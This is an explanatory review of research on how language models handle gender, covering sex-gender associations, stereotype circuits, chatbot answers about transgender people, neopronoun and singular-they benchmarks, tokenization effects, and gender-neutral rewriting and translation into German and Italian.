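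The survey also measures people's beliefs, which may be wrong. The US answers correlated at 0.95 with official statistics, although only 30 Americans took part. In India the correlation was 0.42 across all 12 jobs but 0.89 for five in the formal sector. Official surveys tend to undercount women's informal work, so where people's answers and the official statistics disagree, it is unclear which are closer to the truth.

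### Linking bodies to gender

Most people accept that the facts about gender and jobs could change. The link between bodies and gender is more contentious. Hafner and colleagues tested it in 16 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families, which ranged from 60 million to 71 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They gave each model ten openings, such as "The person who has testosterone is". Five used typically male characteristics and five used typically female ones.

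For each opening, they measured the probability of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term used by some Indigenous people in North America. The largest Llama and Mistral models preferred the conventional ending, such as "a man" after "testosterone", in all ten cases. The largest models in the other families did so in most cases. No model ranked any of the last five endings first.

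The researchers compared the gender terms with 47 nouns, such as "windscreen". They suggest that if a term was less probable than the typical noun in this set, the model may not have learned that the term describes a person. The largest T5 model consistently gave all five terms a lower probability than the typical noun, and the largest Mistral model did the same for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit".

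They also gave each model one score for how closely it tied sex to gender. The scores ran from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for the largest Mistral model. The rank correlation between size and score was 0.89, where 1 would mean that a larger model always scored higher. They concluded that larger models link sex and gender more tightly.

### Checking the score

The score has a problem. The paper defines it as

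$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\sum_{s \in S}\delta(g,s)\,\log P(g \mid s)$$

Here $G$ is the set of seven gender terms, $S$ is the set of ten sex characteristics, and $P(g \mid s)$ is the probability of a term after an opening. The weight $\delta$ is +1 for the conventional term and −1 for each of the other six. Hafner and colleagues read a score above zero as a sign of the folk model.

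A model with no preference should score zero. But if it gives all seven terms the same probability $p$, the formula gives

$$\frac{10}{7}\,(\log p - 6\log p) = -\frac{50}{7}\log p$$

Seven equally likely endings can each have a probability of at most 1/7, so with natural logarithms the score is at least 13.9. If each ending had a probability of one in a million, the score would be about 99. The formula therefore gives a perfectly even-handed model a high score.

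The published scores, all between 0.42 and 3.22, are too low to have come from this formula. The researchers may have subtracted the average of the other six terms instead of their sum, which would give a score of zero to a model that treats all the terms equally. The results caption mentions six gender terms, although the method lists seven. The appendix doesn't explain either discrepancy, and the paper doesn't link to its code. Until someone resolves the discrepancies, the correlation of 0.89 is weak evidence.

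Word length is another difficulty. Models break many words into pieces, and the researchers multiplied the pieces' probabilities. If "nonbinary" has three pieces with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, the whole word gets 0.0045, less than half the probability of its first piece. The 47 nouns have 9 to 13 letters, which partly corrects for length. But they include "apartment" and "marketing", which are far more common in text than "genderqueer", so a low probability may only mean that a word is rare.

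A different comparison in the same study avoids both problems by using the same ending each time, so its length and rarity don't vary. The researchers checked how the probability of that ending changed between paired openings, such as "testosterone" and "estrogen". In most cases, "a man" was more likely after the male characteristic and "a woman" after the female one, and the pattern was more consistent in larger models. The general finding that models link sex to gender therefore doesn't depend on the faulty score.

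The illness test also checks whether the same word, such as "depression", becomes more likely when the opening mentions a nonbinary person instead of a man. The researchers call the link between gender-diverse terms and mental illness consistent, but in the largest Llama model the difference between the 40 mental and 70 physical conditions was significant for only two of the six groups compared with men.

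"Body dysmorphia", a preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance, was often among the illnesses that gained most. The word list didn't include "gender dysphoria", the diagnosis for distress about a mismatch between gender and body, so "body dysmorphia" may have gained because it was the most similar term available. The 16 models had training data ending between 2017 and 2023, and none is a current chatbot, so the results may not apply to systems people use now.

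### The reply from base rates

Someone can accept all these results and still deny that they show bias. Most people with high testosterone are men, so a model that completes the sentence with "a man" has learned something true. Suppose 994 of every 1,000 people with a prostate are men. A model that raises the probability of "a man" from 80% to 99% has become more accurate, and larger models are generally better at prediction. Hafner and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of the folk model, so they in effect adopt the equal-numbers baseline, which makes little sense for prostates.

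Hafner (2025), in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, answers that a cisgender woman with polycystic ovary syndrome, a transgender woman and an intersex person may all have raised testosterone, and that this doesn't make any of them a man. These examples show why the statistical link between testosterone and being a man is a poor basis for decisions about particular people, though they don't disprove the link, since a tendency can have exceptions.

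To see the difference, suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with a prostate, of whom 994 are registered as men and six as women or non-binary. A program that offers prostate checks to everyone registered as a man finds 99.4% of these patients but misses the same six every year. If the clinic records which organs patients have, the program can use those records instead of inferring organs from gender. Someone who believes that sex defines gender could support this change too, because all 1,000 patients would be offered checks.

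Hafner and colleagues worry most about misdiagnosis. Doctors sometimes blame a physical illness on a patient's mental health and delay treatment, and a model that links gender-diverse people with mental illness might do the same. The researchers didn't compare the models' associations with medical data, so some of the associations may reflect real differences between groups in how common illnesses are. But even an accurate group average would do little to explain why a particular transgender patient has chest pain.

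But the study didn't test any model's diagnoses. Abdullah X's experiments with surnames showed that a strong association need not affect decisions when a model has better evidence about the person. A more direct test would give a model pairs of medical records that differ only in whether the patient is transgender, and compare the diagnoses. Another would state that Alex is a woman with high testosterone and check whether the model later calls her "he".

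Hafner and colleagues also have a broader concern, based on Butler's theory that language helps to create gender. If models keep repeating the usual associations, people may find the exceptions harder to imagine. This could happen even if the associations are statistically accurate, but the study doesn't measure any effect on readers.

### Removing the stereotype but keeping the fact

Developers who want to keep the link between "woman" and "she" while weakening the one between "nurse" and "she" need a way to change one without the other. Veloso and Schütze tested whether this is possible in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo (7 billion). Some of their prompts involve what they call factual gender, where a word's meaning determines the pronoun. For example, "The woman is nice, isn't" should continue with "she". In others, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", only a stereotype suggests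 "she".

Researchers used 6,992 prompts to look for circuits, the smallest sets of connections in a model that reproduce at least 80% of its behaviour on a task. The circuits for facts and stereotypes overlapped heavily. If they had been separate, a developer could have disabled one and left the other intact. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from stereotyped words fully reproduced the model's behaviour when the clue was a pronoun. Switching off the artificial neurons most important for stereotypes also sharply reduced the models' ability to match words like "woman" with the right gender.

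Part of the overlap may arise because both kinds of prompt require the model to produce a gendered word. They would share the connections for doing that even if the model stored facts and stereotypes separately. Circuits transferred slightly better between tasks with the same kind of answer, which supports this explanation to some extent. Whatever the cause of the overlap, the damage from switching off neurons rules out that crude remedy in two fairly small models, though a more selective method might still work.

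Bias tests can hide this damage. The models' results on stereotyped prompts could look better after the change because the models had become worse at gender in general. Developers therefore also need to test factual gender, and must decide what counts as factual. DiFair, one of the tests that Veloso and Schütze used, treats biological references as clues to gender. A model that stopped linking ovaries with "she" could score lower on such a test, although Hafner and colleagues would regard the change as an improvement.

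### When accurate answers can still mislead

A chatbot can also give a distorted picture with statements that are all true. *Revealed* (Parsons, 2026) reports an investigation released in October 2026 by QueerAF, a British LGBTQIA+ publication. The researcher Chloe Turner asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 168 questions about transgender people. The questions drew on a survey of the publication's readers and covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics. In 94% of the 504 answers, the chatbot used at least one legal or medical term.

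Taylor (2026), in *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create*, reports that the investigation rated four in five answers fully accurate and found nothing acutely harmful in two-thirds. Turner created four fictional users, based partly on questions and concerns from more than 180 readers. One was Maureen, a mother in England whose child has just come out as transgender. Gemini told her that a school rule about toilets was normal and suggested focusing on practical arrangements instead of objecting to it.

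QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) has a clear standpoint. It states that the team strongly suspected the chatbots would give largely transphobic information, argues that generative AI currently does more harm than good, and uses the findings to appeal for paying members. It also calls the Cass Review, a 2024 report on gender services for young people in England, "widely discredited", which the review's supporters would dispute. None of this invalidates the counts, and the favourable results are more credible because they went against the team's expectations.

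The 94% figure is hard to interpret because it has no baseline. Questions about healthcare and policy naturally lead to medical and legal terms, and a long answer needs only one such term to be counted. "Why are some people transgender?" is a question about causes, so words like "biological" and "psychological" are unsurprising. The researchers could ask matching questions about other groups, such as why some people are gay, and count the same terms. They could also compare the chatbots' answers with British newspapers, which Parsons suggests are a source of the pattern.

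Turner argues that an answer can be accurate "in a narrow sense" and still be distorted, because it treats transgender people as a matter for doctors and courts and leaves out what they know about their own lives. This applies the third baseline to a whole group, which is harder than applying it to a nurse's pronoun, because transgender people disagree with one another and some would describe their own experience in medical terms.

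Individual answers are better evidence than the total. When asked how much risk transgender women pose to other women in public toilets, Claude answered that the physical risk was "statistically negligible", then described the public dispute and the views of campaigners on both sides. QueerAF regards this as false balance. Both parts of the answer can be true, but the question was about risk, and ending with the dispute may leave readers less sure of an answer that the evidence had settled. Taylor gives a clearer example. Someone who asks what "non-binary" means may get a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex, which doesn't answer the question, and readers can see this without comparing answers about other groups.

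## Why language models get singular they and neopronouns wrong

A chatbot can define "non-binary" correctly and still call a non-binary person "she". If a user writes that Alex goes by "xe" and the chatbot refers to Alex as "her", the reply contradicts what the user wrote, whether or not people have a duty to use the pronouns others choose. The usual explanation is that models learn from text in which "xe" hardly ever appears, which developers could remedy with more text that uses it. But a model may also rely on a person's name even when the user has stated the pronoun, mix up two people in the same passage, or treat "they" as a plural, and extra text might not fix these problems.

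### The first tests

Cao and Daumé III tested five coreference systems on 95 documents they had collected, many of them about non-binary people. The best system reached an F1 score of 34 out of 100, although one of the five had scored 60 on a standard test collection. Both researchers labelled the documents, and their agreement score was 92, so people could follow the texts well enough.

A system has to recognise a word as a pronoun before it can work out whom the word refers to. The five systems recognised at least 95% of "he" and "she", about 90% of "they" and only about 13% of neopronouns. Two of them recognised no neopronouns. Some programs look pronouns up in a fixed list, so they would miss "xe" however much text their developers collected.

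Language models have no such list, so how often a pronoun appears in text matters more for them. In the Wikipedia text that Dev and colleagues examined, "xe" was thousands of times rarer than "he" and usually named an organisation. "Ze" appeared about 7,400 times, mostly as a Polish word. The researchers then tested whether BERT could fill in the missing pronoun in sentence pairs like "Alex went to the hospital for xir appointment. [blank] was feeling sick". They used 919 names with no strong link to either gender. BERT ranked the matching pronoun first 86.1% of the time for "he", 78.5% for "she", 52.1% for "they" and never for "xe" or "ze". Dev and colleagues attribute the last two results to BERT's vocabulary, which has no entry for either word.

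The result for "they" needs a different explanation, because "they" appeared 4.9 million times in the same text, slightly more often than "she", though most of those uses were plural. To test how well BERT separates the singular and plural meanings, the researchers hid the pronoun and trained one version to tell plural "they" from "he" and another to tell it from singular "they". On new sentences with plural "they", the first version was right 83.3% of the time and the second only 67.7%.

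### Following a stated pronoun

*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tested whether models use the pronouns that a text states outright. One item gives Aamari's pronouns as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself" and continues: "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ...?" The right answer is "xem", but the model GPT-J chose "her". The test has 3.8 million items, covering 11 sets of pronouns in five grammatical forms and 500 first names. For each blank, the model's answer is the pronoun it gives the highest probability among the 11 in the required form.

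The 19 models, none with more than 7.1 billion parameters, averaged 75.9% accuracy on "he" and "she", 34.2% on "they" and 7.7% on neopronouns. Picking one of the 11 options at random would give about 9%. The models did slightly worse than that on neopronouns because they kept choosing more familiar words.

If scarcity were the whole explanation, accuracy should rise with the number of documents that contain a pronoun. The table shows the counts for C4, a large collection of web text used to train some of the models:

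| Pronoun | Documents in C4 (millions) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| they | 769.3 | 34.2 |
| he | 552.7 | 75.4 |
| she | 348.0 | 76.3 |
| e | 248.7 | 5.9 |
| co | 172.0 | 2.1 |
| xe | 2.5 | 14.1 |
| thon | 2.1 | 18.1 |

Among the eight neopronouns in the test, the more common strings tended to score worse. "Co" is common because it abbreviates "Colorado" and "company", and seeing it millions of times in addresses teaches a model nothing about its use as a pronoun. The counts are therefore consistent with the scarcity explanation, but they show that developers would need text that uses these words as people's pronouns.

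Names are a bigger problem for that explanation. After a statement that someone's pronoun was "he", the models used "he" 92.1% of the time if the name was typically male and 34.7% of the time if it was typically female. The models had plenty of examples of "he", which is one of the most common words in English, but few of someone named Margaret who goes by "he". No collection of text could cover every combination of name and pronoun, so a model needs to learn the general rule that a statement about a person overrides whatever the name suggests.

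Individual models also differed widely from the average. In the OPT family, accuracy on "they" rose from 21.2% in a small version to 94.2% in the largest, while BLOOM models got slightly worse with size. Giving a model solved examples before each question helped with neopronouns. With 20 examples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7%, but its accuracy on "they" fell from 92.5% to 80.7%. Hossain and colleagues caution that it is unclear how developers could use such examples in real products.

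### Continuing a text about someone

Filling in a blank is easier than writing several sentences. *I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues, 2023) introduced TANGO, a dataset of 2,880 openings based on sentences from the Nonbinary Wiki, a community-written site. One opening says that Casey is an American actor and that "they are known for their roles in film". The model continues the text, and a program checks whether the first pronoun in the continuation matches the one in the opening.

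According to human readers, GPT-2 kept "he" or "she" in 82% of cases, "they" in 46% and neopronouns in 10%. ChatGPT, then newly released, did much better in the automatic check, with 96%, 95% and 74% respectively. The human readers' figures are approximate because the readers also had trouble with neopronouns. In a trial, paid online workers misjudged 45% of the items with neopronouns, and a short lesson reduced this to 17%.

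The older models kept "they" more often for someone like "the cellist in my orchestra" than for a person with a name, though in one of three models the difference was only about one percentage point. English speakers show the same pattern, and the models seem to have learned the older use of "they", for strangers, better than its newer use for a known person. The models also made grammatical errors with neopronouns. When they used "fae" as a subject, they wrote "the fae" or "a fae" in 43% of cases, as if it were the noun "fae". ChatGPT made almost no errors of this kind.

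TANGO also tests what models write after a sentence that discloses someone's gender, such as "Cypress is genderfluid and ...". Google's Perspective, a separate program, rated how toxic each continuation was. It flagged 16% of the continuations about genderfluid people, 11% about genderqueer people, 4% about women, 3% about nonbinary and transgender people, and 0.5% about men. Disclosures with "came out as" usually led to less toxic text than those with "is".

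Some of these differences may come from Perspective. One continuation it flagged mainly repeated that a genderqueer person was a lesbian, which is hardly abusive. Ovalle and colleagues checked 20 flagged texts about transgender people and agreed with 19 of the flags, but they didn't report a similar check for the other groups. All the disclosures were in the third person and the models were not chatbots, so the test doesn't show how a chatbot replies to users who disclose their own gender.

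### How a rare pronoun breaks into pieces

"The fae" suggests that a model may fail to treat a neopronoun as a pronoun at all. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, trace this problem to the way models divide text. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Developers give a model a fixed vocabulary of pieces of text, called tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and keeps merging the pair that most often occurs side by side.
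2. "Her" is frequent enough to become one token. "Xem" is not, so the tokenizer splits it into "x" and "em", and it splits "xirself" into "x", "ir" and "self".
3. The model learns a list of numbers for each token. "Em" also occurs inside many unrelated words, so its numbers reflect those words as well.
4. The model therefore learns the grammar of "xem" badly and tends to choose a pronoun whose grammar it has learned well.

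The researchers tested this on Pythia, a family of small open models. They trained the models further on Wikipedia biographies after changing some of the "he" and "she" forms to forms of "xe". Some versions kept the original tokenizer, and others had a whole token for every form of "xe". The table gives results for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, trained on text with a tenth of the pronouns changed to "xe". The last column shows how often the model preferred an ungrammatical sentence with a word like "the" or "these" before the pronoun.

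| Version | Used "xe" when stated (%) | Chose the wrong form of "xe" (%) | Preferred "the xe" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.7 | 78.6 | 85.0 |
| Further training, original tokens | 14.5 | 60.0 | 89.5 |
| Further training, whole tokens | 37.8 | 56.9 | 27.0 |
| Whole tokens, only the tokens' numbers retrained | 53.6 | 60.5 | 34.8 |

The second and third versions used the same text, so the rise from 14.5% to 37.8% must come from the difference in tokens. The best result was 58.4%, after training on text in which half the pronouns had been changed to "xe". Retraining only the numbers that represent the tokens lowered accuracy on "he" from 96.8% to 85.0%.

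There is weaker evidence that splitting pronouns into several tokens leads to misgendering by making the model's grammar worse. When the pronouns were kept as whole tokens, the model mostly stopped treating "xe" as a noun, but it still chose the wrong form about as often as before. The MISGENDERED test results for different grammatical forms don't fit this explanation well either. Subject forms like "xe" and "ey" usually stay whole, while reflexive forms like "xemself" are always split, so models should do best on subject forms. But average accuracy was 3.2% for subject forms and 12.5% for reflexive ones. This comparison is only rough, because the models came from several families with different tokenizers.

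The tokenizer splits "xem" only because the word is rare, but developers can fix the splitting without finding new text about people who go by "xe".

### Newer models

Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, repeated the MISGENDERED test on five newer models in July 2025. These are some of the results when the models saw no solved examples:

| Model | he (%) | she (%) | they (%) | xe (%) | thon (%) | vi (%) |
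|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 100 | 99.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 46.5 | 70.0 | 1.2 |

GPT-4o now handles rare pronouns almost as well as common ones, and Claude made more mistakes with "he" than with "xe". Neopronouns remained far less common than "he" between 2023 and 2025, so these models must have learned to follow the statement itself. The two Qwen models still do worse with rare pronouns.

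The rarity of some pronouns can't explain DeepSeek's results, since the model did far better on "thon" than on "he". A few solved examples raised its accuracy from 21.0% to 77.9% on "he" and from 24.0% to 99.7% on "they", so a more likely explanation is that it often misunderstood the task until it saw how the answer should look. Tang and colleagues suggest instead that it may have had less English training text, but that would hardly make "he" harder than "thon".

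Names still affect some of these models' answers. In another part of the study, the models read a sentence like "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and chose whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. When someone with a female name was called "he", Claude gave the expected answer, "male", only 41.7% of the time, compared with 98.5% for male names. However, the test counts "non-binary" as the only right answer for anyone who goes by a neopronoun, although a person's pronoun doesn't establish their gender. The test is therefore better at measuring whether names distract a model than whether the model identifies people's gender correctly.

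*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* reports worse results on following pronouns than Tang and colleagues found. It tested 22 models by having them continue openings adapted from TANGO. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest average accuracy, 75%, followed by GPT-4o with 73%, while GPT-2 reached 22%. Some of the difference from Tang and colleagues' results arises because a continuation may contain no pronoun, which lowers a model's score even though it misgenders nobody. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored low because almost half its texts contained no pronoun.

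The index then turns the accuracies into a fairness score:

$$\text{GDR} = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average accuracy across the 11 sets of pronouns and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The formula mainly rewards consistency. A model that is right 10% of the time with every set gets a perfect score of 1. A model that is always right with ten of the sets and right half the time with the eleventh gets about 0.87, although everyone would be better off with it.

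The same study found that the strongest models solved school math problems about equally well whichever pronoun the problem contained. An unfamiliar pronoun evidently doesn't stop a model from processing the rest of a text correctly, at least when the text names only one person.

### Two people in one passage

A model can pass many of these tests by repeating the pronoun it has just seen, because only one person and one pronoun appear. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) prevents this by adding a sentence about someone else. The text might say that a technician thought "he had been having a bad day" and that a customer felt energetic because "she had slept deeply", then ask for the technician's pronoun. Even one added sentence sharply reduced accuracy, including for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

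*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) puts the earlier study's drop at 34%, in a task where people make almost no errors. Without the added sentence, the models did best with "he", then "she", then "they", and worst with "xe". That order could arise because some pronouns are rare in training data. But rarity doesn't explain the drop well, because the technician and the customer can go by "he" and "she", which models have seen millions of times. The models seem to have had trouble keeping track of which pronoun belonged to whom.

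When a model confuses two people in a text, it is more likely to use the wrong pronoun if one of them goes by "xe" or "they", because nearly everyone else in the text will have a different pronoun. If it confuses two women who both go by "she", it will still use the right one.

*GRUFF* (2026) applies the test to German, where a model has to learn new articles and noun forms as well as new pronouns. In one item, a vet is *die Tierärztin*, whose article and ending mark her as a woman. The second person goes by the neopronoun *xier* and is *dier Besitzer\*in*, "the owner", with a new article and a star in the noun.

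### When no pronoun is stated

If the text doesn't give a pronoun, a model must either guess or leave gender out. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, models continued sentences such as "My friend is a doctor", and none produced a neopronoun. When the sentence mentioned an occupation, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%.

The absence of neopronouns here hardly seems a failure. Few people go by "vi", so a model that picked it for an unknown doctor would nearly always be wrong. The index nevertheless gives its best score to a model that uses all sets of pronouns equally often, not counting "they", which would be the most sensible choice for a friend whose gender is unknown. To get a perfect score, a model would have to use a neopronoun for eight out of ten such friends.

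A model's pronoun guesses also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models wrote "they" more often and "he" less often when the prompt made it obvious that the test was about gender. Models may therefore write "he" more often for ordinary users than they do in bias tests.

*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) used more natural material. A hundred native English speakers wrote 640 short texts, mostly like messages or notes, about a person with a specified name, job, title or family role. In April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each text, once as journalism and once as comedy. If the original had "he" or "she", the models got the person's gender wrong less than 5% of the time. If it had "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender that followed stereotypes, making nurses "she" and doctors "he". For jobs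 without a strong stereotype, they chose "he" more often than "she".

Kotek and colleagues use "gendering" both for replacing "they" and for assigning a gender to someone who has no pronoun in the text, but these are different errors. In one text, a Mrs Thompson is "they" throughout, and GPT-4o changed this to "she" everywhere except inside a quotation. "Mrs" normally indicates a woman, so the guess is understandable, but the writer had already chosen the pronoun. In another text, a social worker has no pronoun, and Gemini called this person a "nice lady" without any basis in the original.

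Some errors happened because "they" can be singular or plural. When a writer who had just met "Mr. Jackson next door" added "They seem fine", Gemini turned him into a family, "the Jacksons". Other errors came from assumptions about couples. When someone called Eli cooked dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o wrote "her husband", and when a writer was about to marry a woman named Kelsey, Gemini made the writer a man. More training text containing "xe" would not prevent any of these errors.

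The texts contain no neopronouns, because their writers didn't use any and the researchers expected models to do even worse with neopronouns. The newest model in these three studies, Claude 4 Sonnet, dates from May 2025, so the error rates may not apply to the chatbots people use at the end of 2026.

### A set of pronouns that keeps growing

Programmers have usually treated pronouns as a closed class, a short list to which speakers almost never add. Neopronouns break that assumption. Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022), in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, proposed requirements for modelling pronouns and compiled a list of them that Hossain and colleagues used for their test. The list includes pronouns that people form from nouns, emojis, numbers or their own names, which Hossain and colleagues left out as too rare. Anyone can coin another, so developers have to decide how a system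 will handle pronouns that did not exist when they built it:

| Approach | What happens to a pronoun coined next year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed list | The system misses it | Someone must keep updating the list |
| Use "they" for everyone who isn't "he" or "she" | The system replaces it with "they" | It misgenders people who go by "xe" |
| Add whole tokens for each form | It works only after more training | Every set has about five forms |
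| Write a placeholder and fill it in afterwards | It works once the user gives its forms | The system must know whom each placeholder refers to |
| State the pronoun in the prompt | It works if the model follows the statement | Nothing guarantees that the model will |

In the placeholder approach, a model would write that Sam lent "[Aamari, object]" a phone, and a simple program would insert "xem". The model never has to learn "xem", so it doesn't matter that the word is rare. Eight LGBTQ+ people who often use neopronouns told Kotek and colleagues that replacing "they" with a neopronoun in this way would work for the ProText texts. The program would also have to change some verbs, since "they are" becomes "xe is".

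Placeholders don't help a model that confuses Aamari with Sam, and they need every form of the pronoun. People often give only two forms, such as "xe/xem", and a program can't work out "xyr" from those. Ordinary models also do worse when forms are missing. In the MISGENDERED test, accuracy on neopronouns was 4.8% when the text gave two forms and 9.4% when it gave all five.

None of these approaches by itself handles people who use more than one set of pronouns, like the 26% in the Trevor Project's survey who combined "they" with "he" or "she". The MISGENDERED test leaves them out. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model could learn a probability for each of a person's pronouns instead of one fixed answer. A simpler solution would be to store the pronouns a person gives, including whether they want a mixture, and let the person change these settings.

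### A test of the data explanation

Researchers could test whether scarce data is the only problem by training a small model from scratch on text in which they had assigned pronouns to people at random. Each of "he", "she", "they" and "xe" would refer to a quarter of the people, regardless of their names and jobs, and every form of "xe" would have its own token. If the model then handled "xe" as reliably as "she", scarcity and its effect on tokens would explain the whole gap between the two in existing models. If the model still did worse with "they" than with "xe", the likely cause would be the plural meaning of "they", because both words would be equally common as singular pronouns.

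The Pythia experiment was similar, but it can't settle the question because the models had already learned "he" and "she" from a far larger collection of text. Even when half the pronouns in the added text were forms of "xe", the models got no more than 58.4% right.

To test models that already exist, a researcher could instead invent a set of pronouns that has never appeared anywhere, give the model all five forms and see whether it uses them. This would also rule out memorisation, which is a risk with the MISGENDERED items because they have been public since 2023 and developers may have trained on them. About 2,200 sentences for each pronoun would be enough to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 7% one by the usual statistical conventions.

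If a model interpreted an invented pronoun as accurately as "he" in passages about one person, that would show it doesn't need training text for each new pronoun. If it then made errors equally often with both pronouns when a passage included a second person, the remaining problem would be keeping track of people, and more training text containing "xe" would do little to fix it.

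## Rewriting and translation: neutral wording or visible gender

An English writer who doesn't know a doctor's gender can avoid specifying it by writing "the doctor" and "they". German and Italian have no everyday equivalent of singular "they", and most of their words for people are either masculine or feminine. A writer who wants to include everyone can remove gender from the text or show more genders in it. These aims can conflict, because gender-neutral wording doesn't explicitly mention women.

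### One sentence, four translations

Suppose a clinic sends its patients the message "A doctor will call you tomorrow" before it knows which doctor will call. A translator into German has at least four options:

| Approach | German | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine default | Ein Arzt ruft Sie morgen an. | Short, standard German | Readers may picture a man |
| Both forms | Eine Ärztin oder ein Arzt ruft Sie morgen an. | Shows that the doctor may be a woman | Longer, and names only two genders |
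| Neutral paraphrase | Jemand aus dem ärztlichen Team ruft Sie morgen an. ("Someone from the medical team ...") | Standard German that covers everyone | Mentions no women and adds a team |
| Gender star | Ein\*e Ärzt\*in ruft Sie morgen an. | Short, and meant to include non-binary people | Not standard spelling, and harder for some people to read |

The star goes between the masculine and feminine endings, which works better for some words than others. "Lehrer\*in" (teacher) contains the whole masculine word *Lehrer*, but "Ärzt\*in" doesn't contain *Arzt*, because the feminine form changes the vowel. In Italian, some writers replace the gendered ending with a schwa, as in "Unə dottorə ti chiamerà domani". Adjectives that describe the doctor need the new ending too. Linguists call such endings neomorphemes. *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language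 Models* (2024) introduced a test of translation into Italian that uses them.

If the English message continues "She has seen your results", the best translation is *eine Ärztin*. The masculine default is an error, and the other three versions leave out the doctor's gender, which the clinic has given. An inclusive translation system therefore has to recognise when the source indicates someone's gender.

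### How automatic rewriting works

Neutral rewriting is easier in English, where it mostly affects pronouns, verbs and a few nouns. Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, built a program that works in three steps:

1. Fixed rules replace "he" and "she" with "they", and words like "fireman" with "firefighter".
2. A parser, which analyses the grammar of a sentence, finds verbs whose subject was "he" or "she". In "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", "grows" becomes "grow" but "is" stays the same, because its subject is "dream".
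3. Some words have two possible replacements, such as "her", which can become "their" or "them". The language model GPT-2 scores both versions, and the program keeps the more probable one.

The researchers ran the program on 15 million Wikipedia sentences and used the results to train a model that rewrites in a single step. They tested both on 500 sentences for which people had prepared correct rewrites. The original sentences had a word error rate of 12.4% against those rewrites. The program reduced this to 0.63% and the model to 0.99%.

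One of the program's errors was "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", where the parser missed the second verb. Both systems made more mistakes on sentences about women, partly because "her" is ambiguous and about 70% of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were masculine. *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021), which describes a similar system, lists errors with contractions, since "he's" can mean "he is" or "he has". GPT-3.5 made a different kind of mistake in an example from *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023), turning "She saw her play baseball" into "They saw themselves play baseball", which changes who was playing.

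A more serious error doesn't affect these scores. The program would change "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911" to "Marie Curie won their second Nobel Prize in 1911". The test would count this as correct, though nothing suggests that Curie went by "they". In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) count neutral wording as misgendering when a system has access to the person's pronouns.

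Sun and colleagues wanted to help people choose their own pronouns, and they warn against systems that infer pronouns nobody has stated. Their program suits someone who asks for "they" or an employer rewriting a job advertisement, but not a collection of biographies. The researchers sensibly excluded sentences about more than one person. "He told her that she had won" would become "They told them that they had won", and readers couldn't tell who had won.

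Newer models sometimes choose neutral wording well without a special program. In an example from Kotek and colleagues, a writer announced an engagement to a woman called Joselyn. GPT-4o rewrote this as news about a "local resident" and "their engagement", which was appropriate because the original didn't give the writer's gender.

### Tests of neutral translation

GeNTE is a set of 1,500 English sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each with two Italian translations, one gendered and one a neutral version by a professional translator. Half of the English sentences don't indicate gender, so a system should translate them neutrally. The other half contain clues like "Mrs" or "he", so the translation should keep the gender. *GFG* (2024), which reuses the set, notes that neutral language is most accepted in institutional writing. A good score is therefore weaker evidence of how well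 a system would handle casual messages or novels.

In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation*, Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) tested Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 on the sentences without gender clues. With no special instructions, only about 3% of the translations were even partly neutral, and most of these seemed to be accidents of literal translation. When the researchers gave GPT-4 three worked examples, 65% to 70% of its translations were fully neutral and about 15% were partly neutral.

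The three evaluators rarely disagreed about whether a translation was neutral but often disagreed about its quality. GPT-4 translated "journalists" as *persone che lavorano nel giornalismo*, "people working in journalism". Two evaluators gave this middling ratings because the same word for "people" appeared again later in the sentence. The third rejected it, partly because not everyone who works in journalism is a journalist. The evaluators found the neutral wording borderline or not fully satisfactory in 20% to 30% of cases.

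Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, extended the test to Spanish, German and Greek. Their dataset, mGeNTE, has 1,500 sentences for each of the four languages. They asked five open language models to label each English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly.

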